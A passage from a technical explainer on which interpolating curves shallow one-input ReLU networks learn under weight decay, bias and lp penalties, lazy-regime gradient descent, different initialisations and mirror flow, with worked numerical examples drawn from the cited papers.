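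Having few corners also doesn't guarantee small weights. A curve can drop from (−2, 4) with slope −21 until x = −1.9, continue with slope −1 through the next two points, and turn to slope 3 at x = 0.5. It fits all five points with two corners, but its slope changes of 20 and 4 add up to 24, four times the smallest possible total. We can make the total as large as we like by moving the first corner closer to x = −2.

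### What a penalty on the biases adds

Boursier and Flammarion's penalty includes the biases, so a slope change c at β contributes |c|√(1 + β²). This breaks the valley's tie in favour of 2|x| − 1. Each corner can be treated as a vector (c, cβ) whose length is its contribution to the penalty. Merging two corners of the same sign within a gap adds their vectors. The corners of the linear spline are (2, −1) and (2, 1), each of length √5, and their sum is (4, 0), of length 4. Two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so merging lowers the penalty unless the corners already coincide. Without the bias penalty, only the first entries count, so merging leaves the total unchanged.

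It follows that the minimiser has at most one corner in each gap. Boursier and Flammarion then describe the curve by its slope at each data point and find the best slopes one gap at a time, a method known as dynamic programming. For the five parabola points, only u remains to be chosen, and the penalty is

√((3 + u)² + 4) + √((3 − u)² + 4).

This is strictly convex in u, so its only minimum is at u = 0, where it is about 7.21. The linear spline has a penalty of about 7.66.

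The shape of the solution depends on where the origin is, because this penalty does. If we move all five points one unit to the right, the same calculation gives u = 1 instead of u = 0.

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, point out that the minimiser with penalised biases is always one of Hanin's minimum-norm interpolants too. The bias penalty therefore acts as a tie-breaker and never accepts a larger total variation to get a better position for a corner. Joshi and colleagues also describe the visible effect. Where the linear spline is convex or concave, the selected curve overshoots it to avoid an extra corner, and this produces spikes beyond the data values, like the dip to −1 in the valley. (These spikes matter a great deal for prediction when the data are noisy.)

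The unique minimiser doesn't always have the fewest corners. Boursier and Flammarion's condition for it to have the fewest is that the line segments joining neighbouring data points bend in the same direction at no more than three points in a row, and they give a counterexample with four. Data from a piecewise linear function can easily satisfy this condition, but six or more points on a parabola violate it. The limit exists because corners can merge freely only within a gap between data points. Removing a corner across a data point changes the slope there, which may increase the total size of the weights.

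The skip connection also affects whether the minimiser is unique. In *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) removed the free straight line, including the output bias, and kept the penalty on the hidden biases. For any number of data points from two upwards, they then constructed infinitely many data sets that each have infinitely many minimisers. In an example with five points, they trained networks of ten units by gradient descent and obtained different minimisers. Such curves agree at the data points but diverge beyond them. Kim and colleagues conjecture that randomly chosen data would almost never have more than one minimiser. For classification, Drabik and colleagues proved uniqueness with or without a skip connection, under mild conditions that include at least three changes of label.

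### Making one large slope change cheaper than two small ones

A different way to break the tie leaves the biases free and changes how the slope changes add up. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, use the penalty

Σ |vᵢwᵢ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1.

At p = 1 this sum is again the sum of absolute slope changes, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the number of active units. For p between 0 and 1, one large slope change adds less to the sum than two smaller ones with the same total. With p = ½, a slope change of 4 adds √4 = 2, while two slope changes of 2 together add 2√2, or about 2.83.

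The four interpolants of the valley points in the table all have a total variation of 4, so weight decay without a bias penalty doesn't favor any of them over the others.

| Curve between −0.5 and 0.5 | Value at x = 0 | Corners | Penalty with biases included | Penalty with p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spline | 0 | 2 | 4.47 | 2.83 |
| Corners at x = ±0.25 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.12 | 2.83 |
| Parabola 2x² − 0.5 | −0.5 | none | 4.16 | infinite |
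| Single corner at x = 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The parabola has an infinite penalty in the last column because it is the limit of curves with more and more small corners. Splitting a slope change of 4 equally among n units gives a penalty of n × (4/n)ᵖ, which grows without bound as n increases when p is below 1.

Nakhleh and Nowak study networks with one input, a skip connection and at least as many units as data points. They prove that, for every p between 0 and 1, every minimiser of this penalty is also a minimum-norm interpolant in Hanin's sense and needs at most N − 2 units for N data points. The penalty therefore excludes curves like the one with slope −21, which minimising the number of corners alone would allow. The minimiser is unique for all but finitely many values of p. When p is below a threshold p\*, which depends on the data, the minimiser has the fewest corners of any interpolant.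 If no more than two neighbouring points share a sign, as in the valley, this is true for every p between 0 and 1.

The proof relies on the penalty being strictly concave in whatever slopes the data leave free. A strictly concave function on a bounded range is lowest at an end, so only finitely many curves remain as candidates. For the parabola points with p = ½, the penalty is √(3 + u) + √(3 − u), which is about 3.46 at u = 0 and 3.41 at u = ±1, so it selects the two extreme curves. They are mirror images with the same slope changes, and the theorem counts such curves as one solution. The bias penalty selected u = 0 for the same five points. At x = 0.5, the three curves have the values 0.5, −0.5 and 0, although each has two corners and the smallest possible total variation.

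These theorems concern global minima, which training may not reach. There is no known efficient way to compute p\*, so a user can't easily check whether a given p is small enough. For networks with several inputs, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that a suitable threshold exists but not that the solution is unique. In their experiments, a network with one input and p = 0.4 found the sparsest interpolant of a synthetic data set. The networks with p = 0.4, 0.7 and 1 all became sparse much earlier in training than networks with ordinary weight decay or no penalty. But the experiments used a specialised algorithm for these penalties, so they provide little evidence about plain gradient descent.

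### When small weights do mean straight lines

For networks with several outputs, the linear spline is usually the interpolant with the smallest weights. If the outputs share hidden units, each unit changes the slope of all of them at the same breakpoint, and the smallest weight penalty it can add is proportional to the length of the vector of slope changes. Suppose a network has two outputs, and their linear splines change slope by (2, 1) at one end of a gap and by (1, 2) at the other. Each vector has length √5, for a total of about 4.47. Merging each output's two corners into one would require a corner of size 3 a third of the way across the gap for the first output, and another of size 3 two thirds of the way across for the second. No single unit can provide both, so the total rises to 6.

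Bending inside the gap adds nothing to the norm only if the two vectors point in the same direction. This often happens with one output, because neighbouring vectors then only need to have the same sign, but it would be a coincidence with two or more. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the linear spline to be the only minimum-norm solution, and Kim and colleagues describe this uniqueness as almost sure.

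## When does gradient descent produce a cubic spline?

Without a weight penalty, any preference among interpolants must come from training itself, and in the lazy regime we can derive that preference completely. The network is then almost linear in the weights that move, so gradient descent ends at the interpolating weights nearest its starting point. Choosing the nearest weights amounts to penalizing squared curvature. If the penalty is equally strong across the data, the result is essentially the natural cubic spline.

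A network can enter the lazy regime in several ways. Williams and colleagues start with output weights that are small compared with the hidden weights. Sahs and colleagues set the output weights to zero and let the scale of the hidden weights grow without limit. Heiss and colleagues don't train the hidden weights. Jin and Montúfar train every weight and rely on width alone, which is closest to ordinary practice.

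### The output weights do almost all the moving

The standard scaling initializes each hidden unit's input weight w and bias b from a fixed distribution, and its output weight v from a distribution with standard deviation proportional to 1/√H, where H is the number of hidden units. Without the 1/√H factor, the sum over the random units would grow with the width.

The derivative of the network's output with respect to v is (wx + b)₊, which doesn't depend on the width. For an active unit, the derivatives with respect to w and b are vx and v, which are of order 1/√H. Gradient descent therefore changes the output weights much faster than the hidden ones. Even the output weights barely move, because the change in the network's output is spread across all H of them.

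Jin and Montúfar bound these movements. If we ignore constants, their bounds imply that in a network of 10,000 units a typical output weight starts at about 0.01 and moves by about 0.0001. A typical hidden weight starts at about 1 and moves by about 0.000001, so the breakpoint −b/w hardly moves.

The proof first replaces the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. For this linear model, training only the output weights gives almost the same function as training all the weights, with a difference of order 1/H throughout training. A theorem by Lee and colleagues then bounds the difference between the linear model and the real network by order 1/√H.

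The argument depends on how the factor 1/√H enters the network. In the neural tangent kernel parametrisation, the output weight is s/√H and training adjusts s. The network can start as the same function, but its derivatives with respect to s are as small as those with respect to w and b, so the hidden weights contribute a comparable share of the change in the function. Jin and Montúfar point out that their derivation fails in this case. Williams and colleagues found that this scaling adds terms that penalise first derivatives. With suitable uniform initialisation, the curve still consists of cubic pieces, but their formula allows corners at the data points, so a network whose weights barely move does not necessarily produce a natural cubic spline.

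### The nearest weights that fit

With the hidden weights fixed, the network is linear in its output weights, so gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution closest to its starting point. This is because each gradient step changes the output weights by a linear combination of N vectors, one for each data point, containing the outputs of all H hidden units at that point. The total change is therefore also a linear combination of these vectors.

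Any other output weights that fit the data give the same output at every data point as the weights gradient descent finds. The difference between the two sets of weights is therefore perpendicular to all N vectors, and so to the total movement. By Pythagoras, the other weights are farther from the start.

Jin and Montúfar prove this for gradient descent with finite steps if the gradients at the data points are linearly independent, as they almost always are when parameters outnumber data points. The step size must stay below a limit proportional to 1/H, because each step changes all H output weights and the effects of those changes add up. Below the limit, the step size doesn't affect where training ends.

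Let f₀ be the function the network computes before training and Δvᵢ the change in the i-th output weight. Training then minimises

Σ (Δvᵢ)² subject to Σ Δvᵢ (wᵢxⱼ + bᵢ)₊ = yⱼ − f₀(xⱼ) for every data point j.

The linear model ends at exactly the nearest interpolating weights. Jin and Montúfar say it is unclear whether the real network does too, but their theorem doesn't require it, because the functions the two models learn are close when the network is wide.

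### From weight changes to curvature

Let g be the change in the function during training, so that the trained network is f₀ + g. The i-th unit changes the slope of g by |wᵢ|Δvᵢ at its breakpoint. If p(x) is the probability density of the breakpoints, a short stretch of width h around x contains about H × p(x) × h of them. Adding up their slope changes and dividing by h gives

g″(x) = p(x) × (average of H|wᵢ|Δvᵢ over units with breakpoints near x).

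Many combinations of weight changes produce the same g″, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose two units share a breakpoint, have input weights of size 1 and 2, and together must change the slope by 5. Changing their output weights by 1 and 2 gives the smallest sum of squares, 1 + 4 = 5. Equal changes of 5/3 give about 5.56, and changing only the second unit's output weight, by 2.5, gives 6.25. Each output weight changes in proportion to its unit's |w| because the same change affects the slope more when |w| is larger.

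In general, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest sum of squares that produces a slope change c is c² / Σ wᵢ², where the sum runs over the units that share the work. In the stretch of width h, the slope change is g″(x) × h, and the sum of wᵢ² is about H × h × ζ(x), where

ζ(x) = p(x) × E[w² | breakpoint at x].

The last factor is the average squared input weight among units with breakpoints at x. The stretch therefore adds h × g″(x)² / (H × ζ(x)) to the total, and adding up all the stretches gives

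Σ (Δvᵢ)² = (1/H) ∫ g″(x)² / ζ(x) dx.

The factor 1/H doesn't affect which curve is best. The curvature penalty function is 1/ζ, so it penalizes bending less where breakpoints are denser or input weights are larger.

If ζ is constant over the range of the data, minimising this integral minimises roughness, and Holladay's theorem gives the natural cubic spline. Some common uniform initialisations make ζ constant near the origin, but Gaussian ones don't. If ζ varies, the same proof works with g″/ζ in place of g″, so g″/ζ is linear between neighbouring data points and the curve bends more where ζ is large. Jin and Montúfar call the result a spatially adaptive spline.

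### Straight lines are not free

The integral ignores straight lines, since they have no curvature, but the network has to build them out of ramps. As before, let r be the density of slope change from right-facing units and l the density from left-facing ones, so that g″ = r + l. If the initial distribution treats both directions alike, each direction accounts for half of ζ. Leaving out the factor 1/H, the full cost is

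∫ (2r² + 2l²)/ζ dx = ∫ (g″² + (r − l)²)/ζ dx.

The difference r − l does not affect the curvature, but it determines which straight line is added to the curve. If r = l everywhere, the second term disappears and the curve includes one particular straight line. Any other line increases the quantity being minimized.

Under gradient descent, the output bias b₀ has little effect on the height of the curve, because it is a single parameter that learns at the same rate as thousands of output weights. Heiss and colleagues note that in the limit of large width, it makes no difference whether the network has this bias. Under weight decay, by contrast, the bias could adjust the height without adding to the penalty.

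Jin and Montúfar deal with the problem by subtracting a suitable straight line from the outputs, which they show makes the second term vanish. In the valley example, the earlier formula for the natural cubic spline is a sum of cubed distances plus the constant −1.6. When ζ is constant, the sum is the part that comes with r = l, so the suitable line is the constant −1.6. Subtracting it changes the four outputs from 2, 0, 0, 2 to 3.6, 1.6, 1.6, 3.6. A very wide network that starts as the zero function and trains on these new outputs returns the natural cubic spline for the original data, raised by 1.6.

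On the original outputs, if the input weights are ±1 and the breakpoints are spread evenly from −2 to 2, minimising the full cost gives about −0.312 at x = 0, compared with −0.3 for the spline. The difference is small here, but it doesn't disappear as the network gets wider.

Jin and Montúfar observed the same effect when they added the line 10x + 10 to a set of five points. The gap between the trained network and the predicted spline stopped shrinking beyond 1,280 units, and they expect a larger gap for steeper or higher lines. As a practical substitute for the exact line, they suggest fitting an ordinary linear regression and training the network on the residuals.

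Heiss and colleagues do not change the data, and their penalty treats the contributions of right-facing and left-facing units separately. If every output in the data is 1, a penalty on curvature alone would give a horizontal line, but their formula gives a U shape that turns upwards beyond the data. Ramps that start on the left and ramps that start on the right overlap across the data, where their slopes cancel and their heights add up. Farther out, the ramps from one side are zero while those from the other keep rising.

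### The starting function stays in the curve

The penalty applies to the change g, so the trained network keeps the shape of its initial function f₀. With constant ζ and suitably adjusted data, the trained network equals f₀ plus the natural cubic spline through the initial errors yⱼ − f₀(xⱼ).

Suppose the network for the valley points starts as f₀(x) = 0.4|x|. The remaining errors are 1.4 at x = ±1.5 and −0.2 at x = ±0.5, and the natural cubic spline through them has the value −0.44 at x = 0. The trained curve is the sum of f₀ and this spline, so it passes through −0.44 at x = 0 instead of −0.3 and keeps the corner from f₀. Gradient descent makes the smoothest change that fits the data, but the final function is still rough if the starting function was.

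Greater width doesn't remove this effect. Under the standard scaling, f₀ is a sum of H random terms of size 1/√H, so its typical size stays the same as H grows. One remedy is to add a copy of every hidden unit with the opposite output weight, so that the network's initial output is exactly zero. Jin and Montúfar do this in their experiments, though their theorem doesn't require it. The other three groups instead start the trained weights at or near zero.

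### What the theorems state

Theorem 5 of Williams and colleagues concerns networks with fixed hidden weights and output weights that start near zero, in the limit of infinitely many units. It states that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches the interpolant that minimises

∫ f″(x)² / ν(x) dx,

where the initial distribution determines ν and the integral covers the inputs where ν is positive. If each bias is uniform over an interval, which may depend on the input weight, the theorem gives a cubic spline. For an ordinary one, the intervals must be wide enough for ν to be constant across the data.

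Jin and Montúfar report a minor error in this description and attribute it to a typo in the computation. Comparing the two formulas shows that ν includes only the breakpoint density p(x) and omits the average of w². With Gaussian weights and biases of equal spread, the penalty at x = 2 should be 25 times the penalty at x = 0, but ν makes it 5 times. The result for uniform initialisation still holds, because p(x) and the average of w² are both constant near the origin.

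Heiss and colleagues raise more serious objections. They argue that the proof shows that the penalties converge as the width grows, but not that their minimisers do. They also argue that it loses the boundary conditions that produce the U shape. Their own theorem resolves both problems for networks with fixed hidden weights. It shows that the values and slopes of the trained curve converge uniformly on any bounded interval.

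Corollary 4 of Sahs and colleagues covers a simpler case, in which the breakpoints are fixed and evenly spaced, the slope changes start at zero, and gradient flow acts directly on the slope changes. If training reaches zero loss, it finds the interpolant with the smallest sum of squared slope changes. As the number of units goes to infinity, this interpolant becomes the natural cubic spline, which minimises ∫ f″². For unevenly spaced breakpoints, Sahs and colleagues divide f″² by the breakpoint density alone. This is correct in their setting because gradient flow on the slope changes doesn't favour units with large input weights.

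Theorem 1 of Jin and Montúfar is the only one of these results in which all the weights train. It assumes the standard scaling, squared loss, gradient descent on the whole data set at every step, and a sufficiently small step size. The distribution of the hidden weights and biases must not have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Then, for any finite data set and a sufficiently wide network, there is a straight line such that, after we subtract it from the outputs, training converges to zero error. With high probability over the random start, the trained function differs by at most order 1/√H from the interpolant g\* of the adjusted data that minimises

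∫ (g\*″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx.

The bound holds uniformly over the part of the data range where ζ is positive. It comes from the gap between the real network and its linear approximation, and from the randomness of a finite sample of hidden units. Quadrupling the width halves the bound, but the theorem doesn't give the constant or the width required.

This proof depends on squared loss, which makes the errors shrink by a fixed linear rule at every step. Jin and Montúfar use that rule to compare the full network with one that trains only its output weights. They also prove the geometric argument about the nearest solution for linear models with other convex losses, provided that the loss has a unique finite minimum. The logistic loss used in classification has no such minimum, so their result doesn't cover it.

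### Why the penalty is squared here and absolute under weight decay

Weight decay penalises the absolute slope change because a unit can split the change between two trainable weights. In the lazy regime, only the output weight moves, so doubling the slope change that a unit adds during training quadruples the squared distance between that weight and its initial value.

Units with nearby breakpoints can lower this penalty by sharing a slope change, although sharing makes no difference under weight decay. A sharp corner therefore has a high penalty in the lazy regime, because few units have breakpoints close enough to share it, whereas a gradual bend can be spread over many more units.

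Heiss and colleagues fix random hidden weights and add an explicit ridge penalty, which penalizes the squares of the output weights. They still get a penalty on squared curvature because the hidden weights can't adapt, so the difference doesn't come from the penalty being implicit.

Jin and Montúfar also explain why the total variation theorem of Savarese and colleagues doesn't describe unpenalised training in the lazy regime. Gradient descent minimises the distance from the starting weights, and those weights are not small. If we shrink them all towards zero so that this distance is close to the size of the trained weights, the linear approximation may no longer hold. The argument that gradient descent finds the nearest solution would then fail too, because it depends on that approximation.

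Squared penalties make the trained curve depend linearly on the outputs. If the network starts as the zero function, doubling all the outputs doubles the curve, and adding two sets of outputs at the same inputs adds their curves. Williams and colleagues write the curve as a weighted sum of functions, one for each data point. These functions depend only on the inputs and the initial distribution, so the outputs affect only the weights. Even with thousands of units, the network can therefore produce only a family of curves with as many dimensions as there are data points, and it can't move its breakpoints to where the outputs bend most. Williams and colleagues describe this as a lack of adaptivity compared with penalties on the absolute second derivative.

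### Stopping early gives a smoothing spline

So far, training has continued until the curve fits every point. If it stops earlier, the curve in the lazy regime resembles a smoothing spline, which minimises

Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx.

A large λ makes the curve almost straight, and as λ approaches zero the curve approaches the natural cubic spline. Jin and Montúfar state that after t steps of size η̄/H, where η̄ is a constant, the network approximately minimises this expression with λ = 1/(η̄t). Training for ten times as many steps therefore divides λ by ten. Their version of the expression also divides the squared curvature by ζ and measures the curvature relative to f₀, as before.

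For the valley points, the smoothing spline's value at x = 0 is 0.62 when λ = 1, −0.05 when λ = 0.1, and −0.27 when λ = 0.01. The value approaches −0.3 as λ goes to zero.

The correspondence rests on Heiss and colleagues' comparison of gradient flow with a ridge penalty on the output weights. In a linear model, the errors at the data points split into independent patterns, each with its own rate s. Broad patterns generally have larger rates than rapid wiggles. Gradient flow that starts from zero and runs for a time T removes a fraction 1 − exp(−2Ts) of each pattern. Minimizing the loss with a ridge penalty of strength μ removes a fraction s/(s + μ).

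Earlier work often matched the two methods by setting μ = 1/T. Heiss and colleagues propose a more accurate rule that matches them on the pattern whose fitted fraction is growing fastest at time T. This pattern has 2Ts = 1, and both methods fit it equally well when the penalty is μ = 1/(2T(e − 1)), or about 0.29/T. The table compares the fractions removed.

| 2Ts | Gradient flow | Ridge with μ = 0.29/T | Ridge with μ = 1/T |
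|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Even with the better rule, the methods differ because gradient flow fits the fast patterns almost completely and leaves more of the slow ones unfitted. Heiss and colleagues prove that the two curves converge as T goes to infinity, but in that limit both are the same interpolant. For shorter training times the match is approximate, and they say several earlier papers assumed this approximation without proof. In their small experiment with noisy data, the two curves and the smoothing spline nearly coincided over the range of the data.

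The match with an ordinary smoothing spline is worst at the start of training. For a very large λ, the smoothing spline is the straight line that best fits the data, which for the valley points is the constant 1. A network that starts as the zero function is still close to zero after a few steps, because it has to learn the straight line too. The penalty that Heiss and colleagues use avoids this mismatch because it also applies to straight lines, so its minimiser is close to zero when the penalty is very strong.

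## How do the initial weights and the optimiser change the curve?

In the lazy regime, the curvature penalty function is 1/ζ(x), where ζ(x) is the density of breakpoints at x times the average squared input weight there. Both factors depend on the distribution of the initial hidden weights and biases, so the same network trained on the same data can produce different curves in software packages that use different initial distributions.

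### The penalty for common initialisations

Jin and Montúfar write ζ directly in terms of the initial distribution. If q(w, b) is the joint density of a unit's input weight and bias, then

ζ(x) = ∫ |w|³ q(w, −wx) dw.

A unit has its breakpoint at x when b = −wx, so the second argument of q is −wx. One factor of |w| converts a density over biases into a density over breakpoints, and the other two give the squared input weight.

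For independent Gaussian weights and biases with mean zero and standard deviations σw and σb, the integral is

ζ(x) = 2σw³σb³ / (π(σb² + x²σw²)²).

With both standard deviations equal to 1, ζ is 2/π at x = 0 and 2/(25π) at x = 2, so the same curvature is penalised 25 times as much at x = 2 as at x = 0. One factor of five comes from the density of breakpoints, 1/(π(1 + x²)), and the other from the average squared input weight, 2/(1 + x²). This average falls with distance from zero because a distant breakpoint needs a bias much larger than the input weight, which in a Gaussian draw usually means the input weight is small.

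The shape of the penalty depends only on the ratio σb/σw. Doubling both standard deviations multiplies ζ by 4 everywhere and so leaves the best curve unchanged. Shrinking only the biases changes the shape considerably. If their variance drops from 1 to 0.1, the penalty at x = 2 becomes 1,681 times the penalty at x = 0.

Uniform initialisation draws w from [−a, a] and b from [−c, c], which makes ζ constant for |x| up to c/a. In that range −wx is a possible bias for every possible w, so the integral doesn't depend on x. Farther out, only units with |w| below c/|x| can have a breakpoint at x, and ζ falls as 1/x⁴. With one input, the library PyTorch by default draws w and b from the same interval, so ζ is constant only from −1 to 1. If the input weights are ±1 instead, ζ is constant between −c and c and zero outside that range, where training can't add curvature because there are no breakpoints.

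The table shows how this affects the curve through the four valley points, by listing the curve's value at x = 0. Each curve is the interpolant with the smallest weighted roughness, for a network that starts as the zero function and can add a straight line without penalty.

| Initialisation | Penalty at x = 2 relative to x = 0 | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, w within ±1, b within ±2 | 1 | −0.30 |
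| Uniform, both within ±1 | 16 | −0.31 |
| Gaussian, both variances 1 | 25 | −0.40 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 for w and 0.1 for b | 1,681 | −0.66 |

The PyTorch default hardly changes the curve. The two outer points lie outside the range where ζ is constant, but this has little effect because the natural cubic spline bends little near its ends. The value in the last row is already closer to the single-corner curve's −1 than to the spline's value. In Jin and Montúfar's experiments, trained networks with these small Gaussian biases also bent most sharply around x = 0.

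In the extreme case, every bias starts at exactly zero, as in the original form of the standard He initialisation, and every breakpoint therefore starts at the origin. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) prove in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* that, for a large class of one-dimensional data distributions, gradient descent from this start will with high probability find only a bad local minimum. The network then essentially performs linear regression, even if the target is curved.

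### Choosing the penalty in advance

Jin and Montúfar show that we can choose almost any positive penalty function ρ(x) and find an initial distribution that produces it. We draw each breakpoint β from a density proportional to 1/ρ, draw the input weight w independently of β, and set b = −wβ. The average squared input weight is then the same at every breakpoint, so ζ is proportional to 1/ρ. The only condition is that 1/ρ has a finite integral, since a probability density must integrate to one. This rules out a constant penalty on the whole line but not on an interval that contains the data.

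Suppose we want the penalty between −2 and 0 to be four times the penalty between 0 and 2. We could put 80% of the breakpoints on the right, or we could spread them evenly and make the input weights on the right twice as large. A very wide network that starts as the zero function learns the same curve either way.

Jin and Montúfar suggest estimating from the data where the target bends most and choosing the initialisation to match, but they don't test this. Sahs and colleagues had already tested a simple version of the idea. They trained 21-unit networks on function values sampled every 0.01 from −2 to 2, and compared a standard initialisation with one that spread the breakpoints uniformly over that range. On a sine function, the uniform breakpoints lowered the average test loss from 4.10 to 2.28. On x²/2, they made no clear difference (0.103 with the standard initialisation and 0.112 with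 the uniform one).

This is weak support for the theory. Each setting had only five runs, and the standard networks' losses on the sine had a standard deviation of 2.25. The function x²/2 bends equally everywhere, so one might have expected uniform breakpoints to help there too. More importantly, a network of 21 units generally can't pass through some 400 points, so the experiment tests whether a small network has breakpoints where they are needed and provides little evidence about which interpolant a wide network learns. Sahs and colleagues observed that breakpoints could not move far from where they started, which is why their initial positions mattered.

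### How rough is a random network?

The trained curve also depends on the function the network computes before training. Sahs and colleagues derived the distribution of this initial function's breakpoints and slope changes at finite width. Under Gaussian initialisation, the breakpoints follow a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Half of them lie within σb/σw of zero, but about 6% lie more than ten times that distance away. Under uniform initialisation, half lie in the range where ζ is constant, and beyond it their density falls as 1/x².

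The slope changes average zero, and in both cases their density has a sharp peak there. Under Gaussian initialisation, the slope changes of units with breakpoints at β follow a Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential, with scale

σbσvσw / √(σb² + σw²β²),

where σv is the standard deviation of the output weights. Corners far from the origin are therefore both rarer and smaller.

The variances of the initial weights determine the expected initial roughness, measured as the sum of squared slope changes. Each slope change is the product of two independent weights, so its expected square is σv²σw², and the expected roughness for H units is Hσv²σw². He initialisation uses variances of 2 for the input weights and 2/H for the output weights, which makes the expected roughness 4 at any width. Glorot initialisation, another common method, gives both sets of weights a variance of 2/(H + 1), so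 the expected roughness is 4H/(H + 1)², or about 0.004 for 1,000 units. Sahs and colleagues also bound the probability of a rougher start. With 1,000 units and He initialisation, the probability that the roughness exceeds 5 is at most about 11%.

They conclude that common initialisations produce very flat functions, which become flatter as the network gets wider. Their formulas support this for Glorot initialisation but not for He initialisation. At any width, a He-initialised network's slope at the far right has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The total variation of its slope grows with the width H, as about 1.27√H. For 1,000 units that is about 40, ten times what is needed to fit the valley data. The curve therefore isn't flat, though it doesn't look jagged because each corner is tiny and neighbouring corners largely cancel.

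### A spiky start

Training doesn't keep everything in the starting function f₀. Write S[y] for the natural cubic spline that takes the values y at the data inputs. If ζ is constant and straight lines are free, a very wide network ends at f₀ + S[y − f₀]. Since the spline depends linearly on the values it passes through, this equals

S[y] + (f₀ − S[f₀]).

The first part is the curve we would get if the network's initial function were zero. The second is f₀ minus the spline through f₀'s values at the data inputs. Training therefore mostly removes the smooth, slowly varying features of f₀ but keeps its variation between the data points.

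Suppose a network for the valley points starts as a tent with height 1 at x = 0 that falls to zero at x = ±0.5 and stays zero beyond. The tent is zero at all four data inputs, so it doesn't affect the loss, and training leaves it in place. The trained curve is therefore 0.7 at x = 0 instead of −0.3.

Sahs and colleagues set the initial weights of a 21-unit network so that it started as a jagged line with 20 breakpoints and random heights between −2 and 2. They then trained it on 20 random points from a simple target function and compared it with a network that had a standard initialisation. Both networks fitted the training points about equally well. On the sine, for example, the final training losses were 0.94 for the jagged start and 1.02 for the standard one. But the network with the jagged start did much worse between the training points. Its average test loss was 151 for x²/2 and 137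 for a cubic polynomial, compared with 3.6 for the standard start in both cases.

The exception was a sawtooth with four peaks, where the two starts did about equally badly (150 and 157), so a smooth start helps only if the target is also smooth.

Sahs and colleagues explain the result by noting that each slope change at the end of training equals its initial value plus the accumulated updates. This holds for any training method, including one that removes every spike, so the explanation also requires that the updates depend on f₀ only through its errors at the data points. A spike between those points does not affect the updates, so they would cancel it only by coincidence. In a related experiment, the group left a gap in the data from −0.5 to 0.5 and measured the roughness of the trained curve inside it. The roughness rose with the variance of the initial weights and fell with width.

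### When the hidden weights contribute as well

In the neural tangent kernel parametrisation, with output weights s/√H, the hidden weights also contribute to the learned function.

The tangent kernel K(x, x′) describes how strongly a gradient step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x. It is the sum, over all trained parameters, of the derivative of the output at x times the derivative at x′. Williams and colleagues compute its limit for a wide network:

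K(x, x′) = E[(wx + b)₊(wx′ + b)₊] + (xx′ + 1) × E[s²] × P(active at both x and x′),

where E is an average over the initial distribution and P is the probability that a random unit is active at both inputs. The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the hidden weights and biases.

The second term adds a penalty on the function's squared first derivative. A small change in one unit's bias raises or lowers the whole sloped side of its ramp by the same amount, so in the linear approximation it adds a step at the breakpoint. Building a function out of steps requires steps in proportion to its slope, just as building one out of ramps requires slope changes in proportion to its curvature. A small change in an input weight adds x times a step, which leads to a similar penalty.

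Corollary 6 of Williams and colleagues combines these contributions. The learned change g is a sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃, split in whichever way makes the total penalty smallest. For input weights of ±1 and breakpoint density p, that penalty is

∫ [ g₁″² + (g₂′² + ((g₃/x)′)²) / E[s²] ] / p dx.

(The printed corollary multiplies the slope terms by E[s²] and has a different power of x in the last one. The form above follows from their kernel and their proof.)

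A penalty on squared slope alone would favour the linear spline, so the combined penalty allows corners at the data points. When the output weights start close to zero, E[s²] is very small, the slope terms become prohibitively large, and the penalty is again on curvature alone.

In the valley, the curve's value at x = 0 depends on which weights train. Suppose the network starts as the zero function, with input weights of ±1 and breakpoints spread evenly from −2 to 2. The value is −0.31 if only the output weights train. If all the weights train in this parametrisation and E[s²] = 1, it is −0.16, about halfway to the linear spline. Making the network wider doesn't remove the difference.

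Slopes matter a little even under the standard scaling, because the network has to build straight lines out of ramps. Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, work out the full penalty, so their result applies to the original outputs without subtracting a line. For input weights of ±1 it is

∫ g″²/p dx + (g′(−∞) + g′(+∞))² + (∫ g″|x| dx − 2g(0))² / E[b²].

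The second term favours opposite slopes at the two ends. When the biases are bounded, the third term favours a U shape if the curve lies mostly above zero and an inverted U if it lies mostly below.

As a result, the height of the data affects the shape of the curve. With the same ±1 weights and evenly spread breakpoints, and only the output weights contributing, the valley curve dips 0.31 below the two middle points. If we raise all four outputs by 10, the dip shrinks to 0.24, and if we lower them by 10, it grows to 0.39. A natural cubic spline would move up or down without changing shape. Liang and Montúfar trained networks on five vertically shifted copies of one data set and got curves with clearly different shapes, which matched the natural cubic spline only at a particular height.

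### Changing the optimiser

Their main subject is mirror descent, a family of training methods that includes gradient descent. Each gradient descent step lowers the loss while keeping the new parameters close to the current ones in squared distance. Mirror descent measures closeness differently, using a convex function φ called the potential. For a single parameter, the distance from a′ to a becomes the Bregman divergence

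D(a, a′) = φ(a) − φ(a′) − φ′(a′)(a − a′),

which is the squared distance when φ(z) = z². In the limit of small steps, called mirror flow, the method divides each parameter's gradient by φ″. Liang and Montúfar apply φ to the distance z that a parameter has moved from its starting value. With φ(z) = z² + z⁴, for instance, φ″ grows with z, so a parameter slows down as it moves away from its start.

Liang and Montúfar prove that in a very wide ReLU network, mirror flow and gradient flow converge to the same function for any potential that applies one function φ to each parameter separately, as long as φ″ is continuous and positive. Examples of such a φ are z² and cosh z. In a linear model with a fixed number of parameters, by contrast, different potentials usually give different solutions, because mirror flow ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest divergence from the initial parameters.

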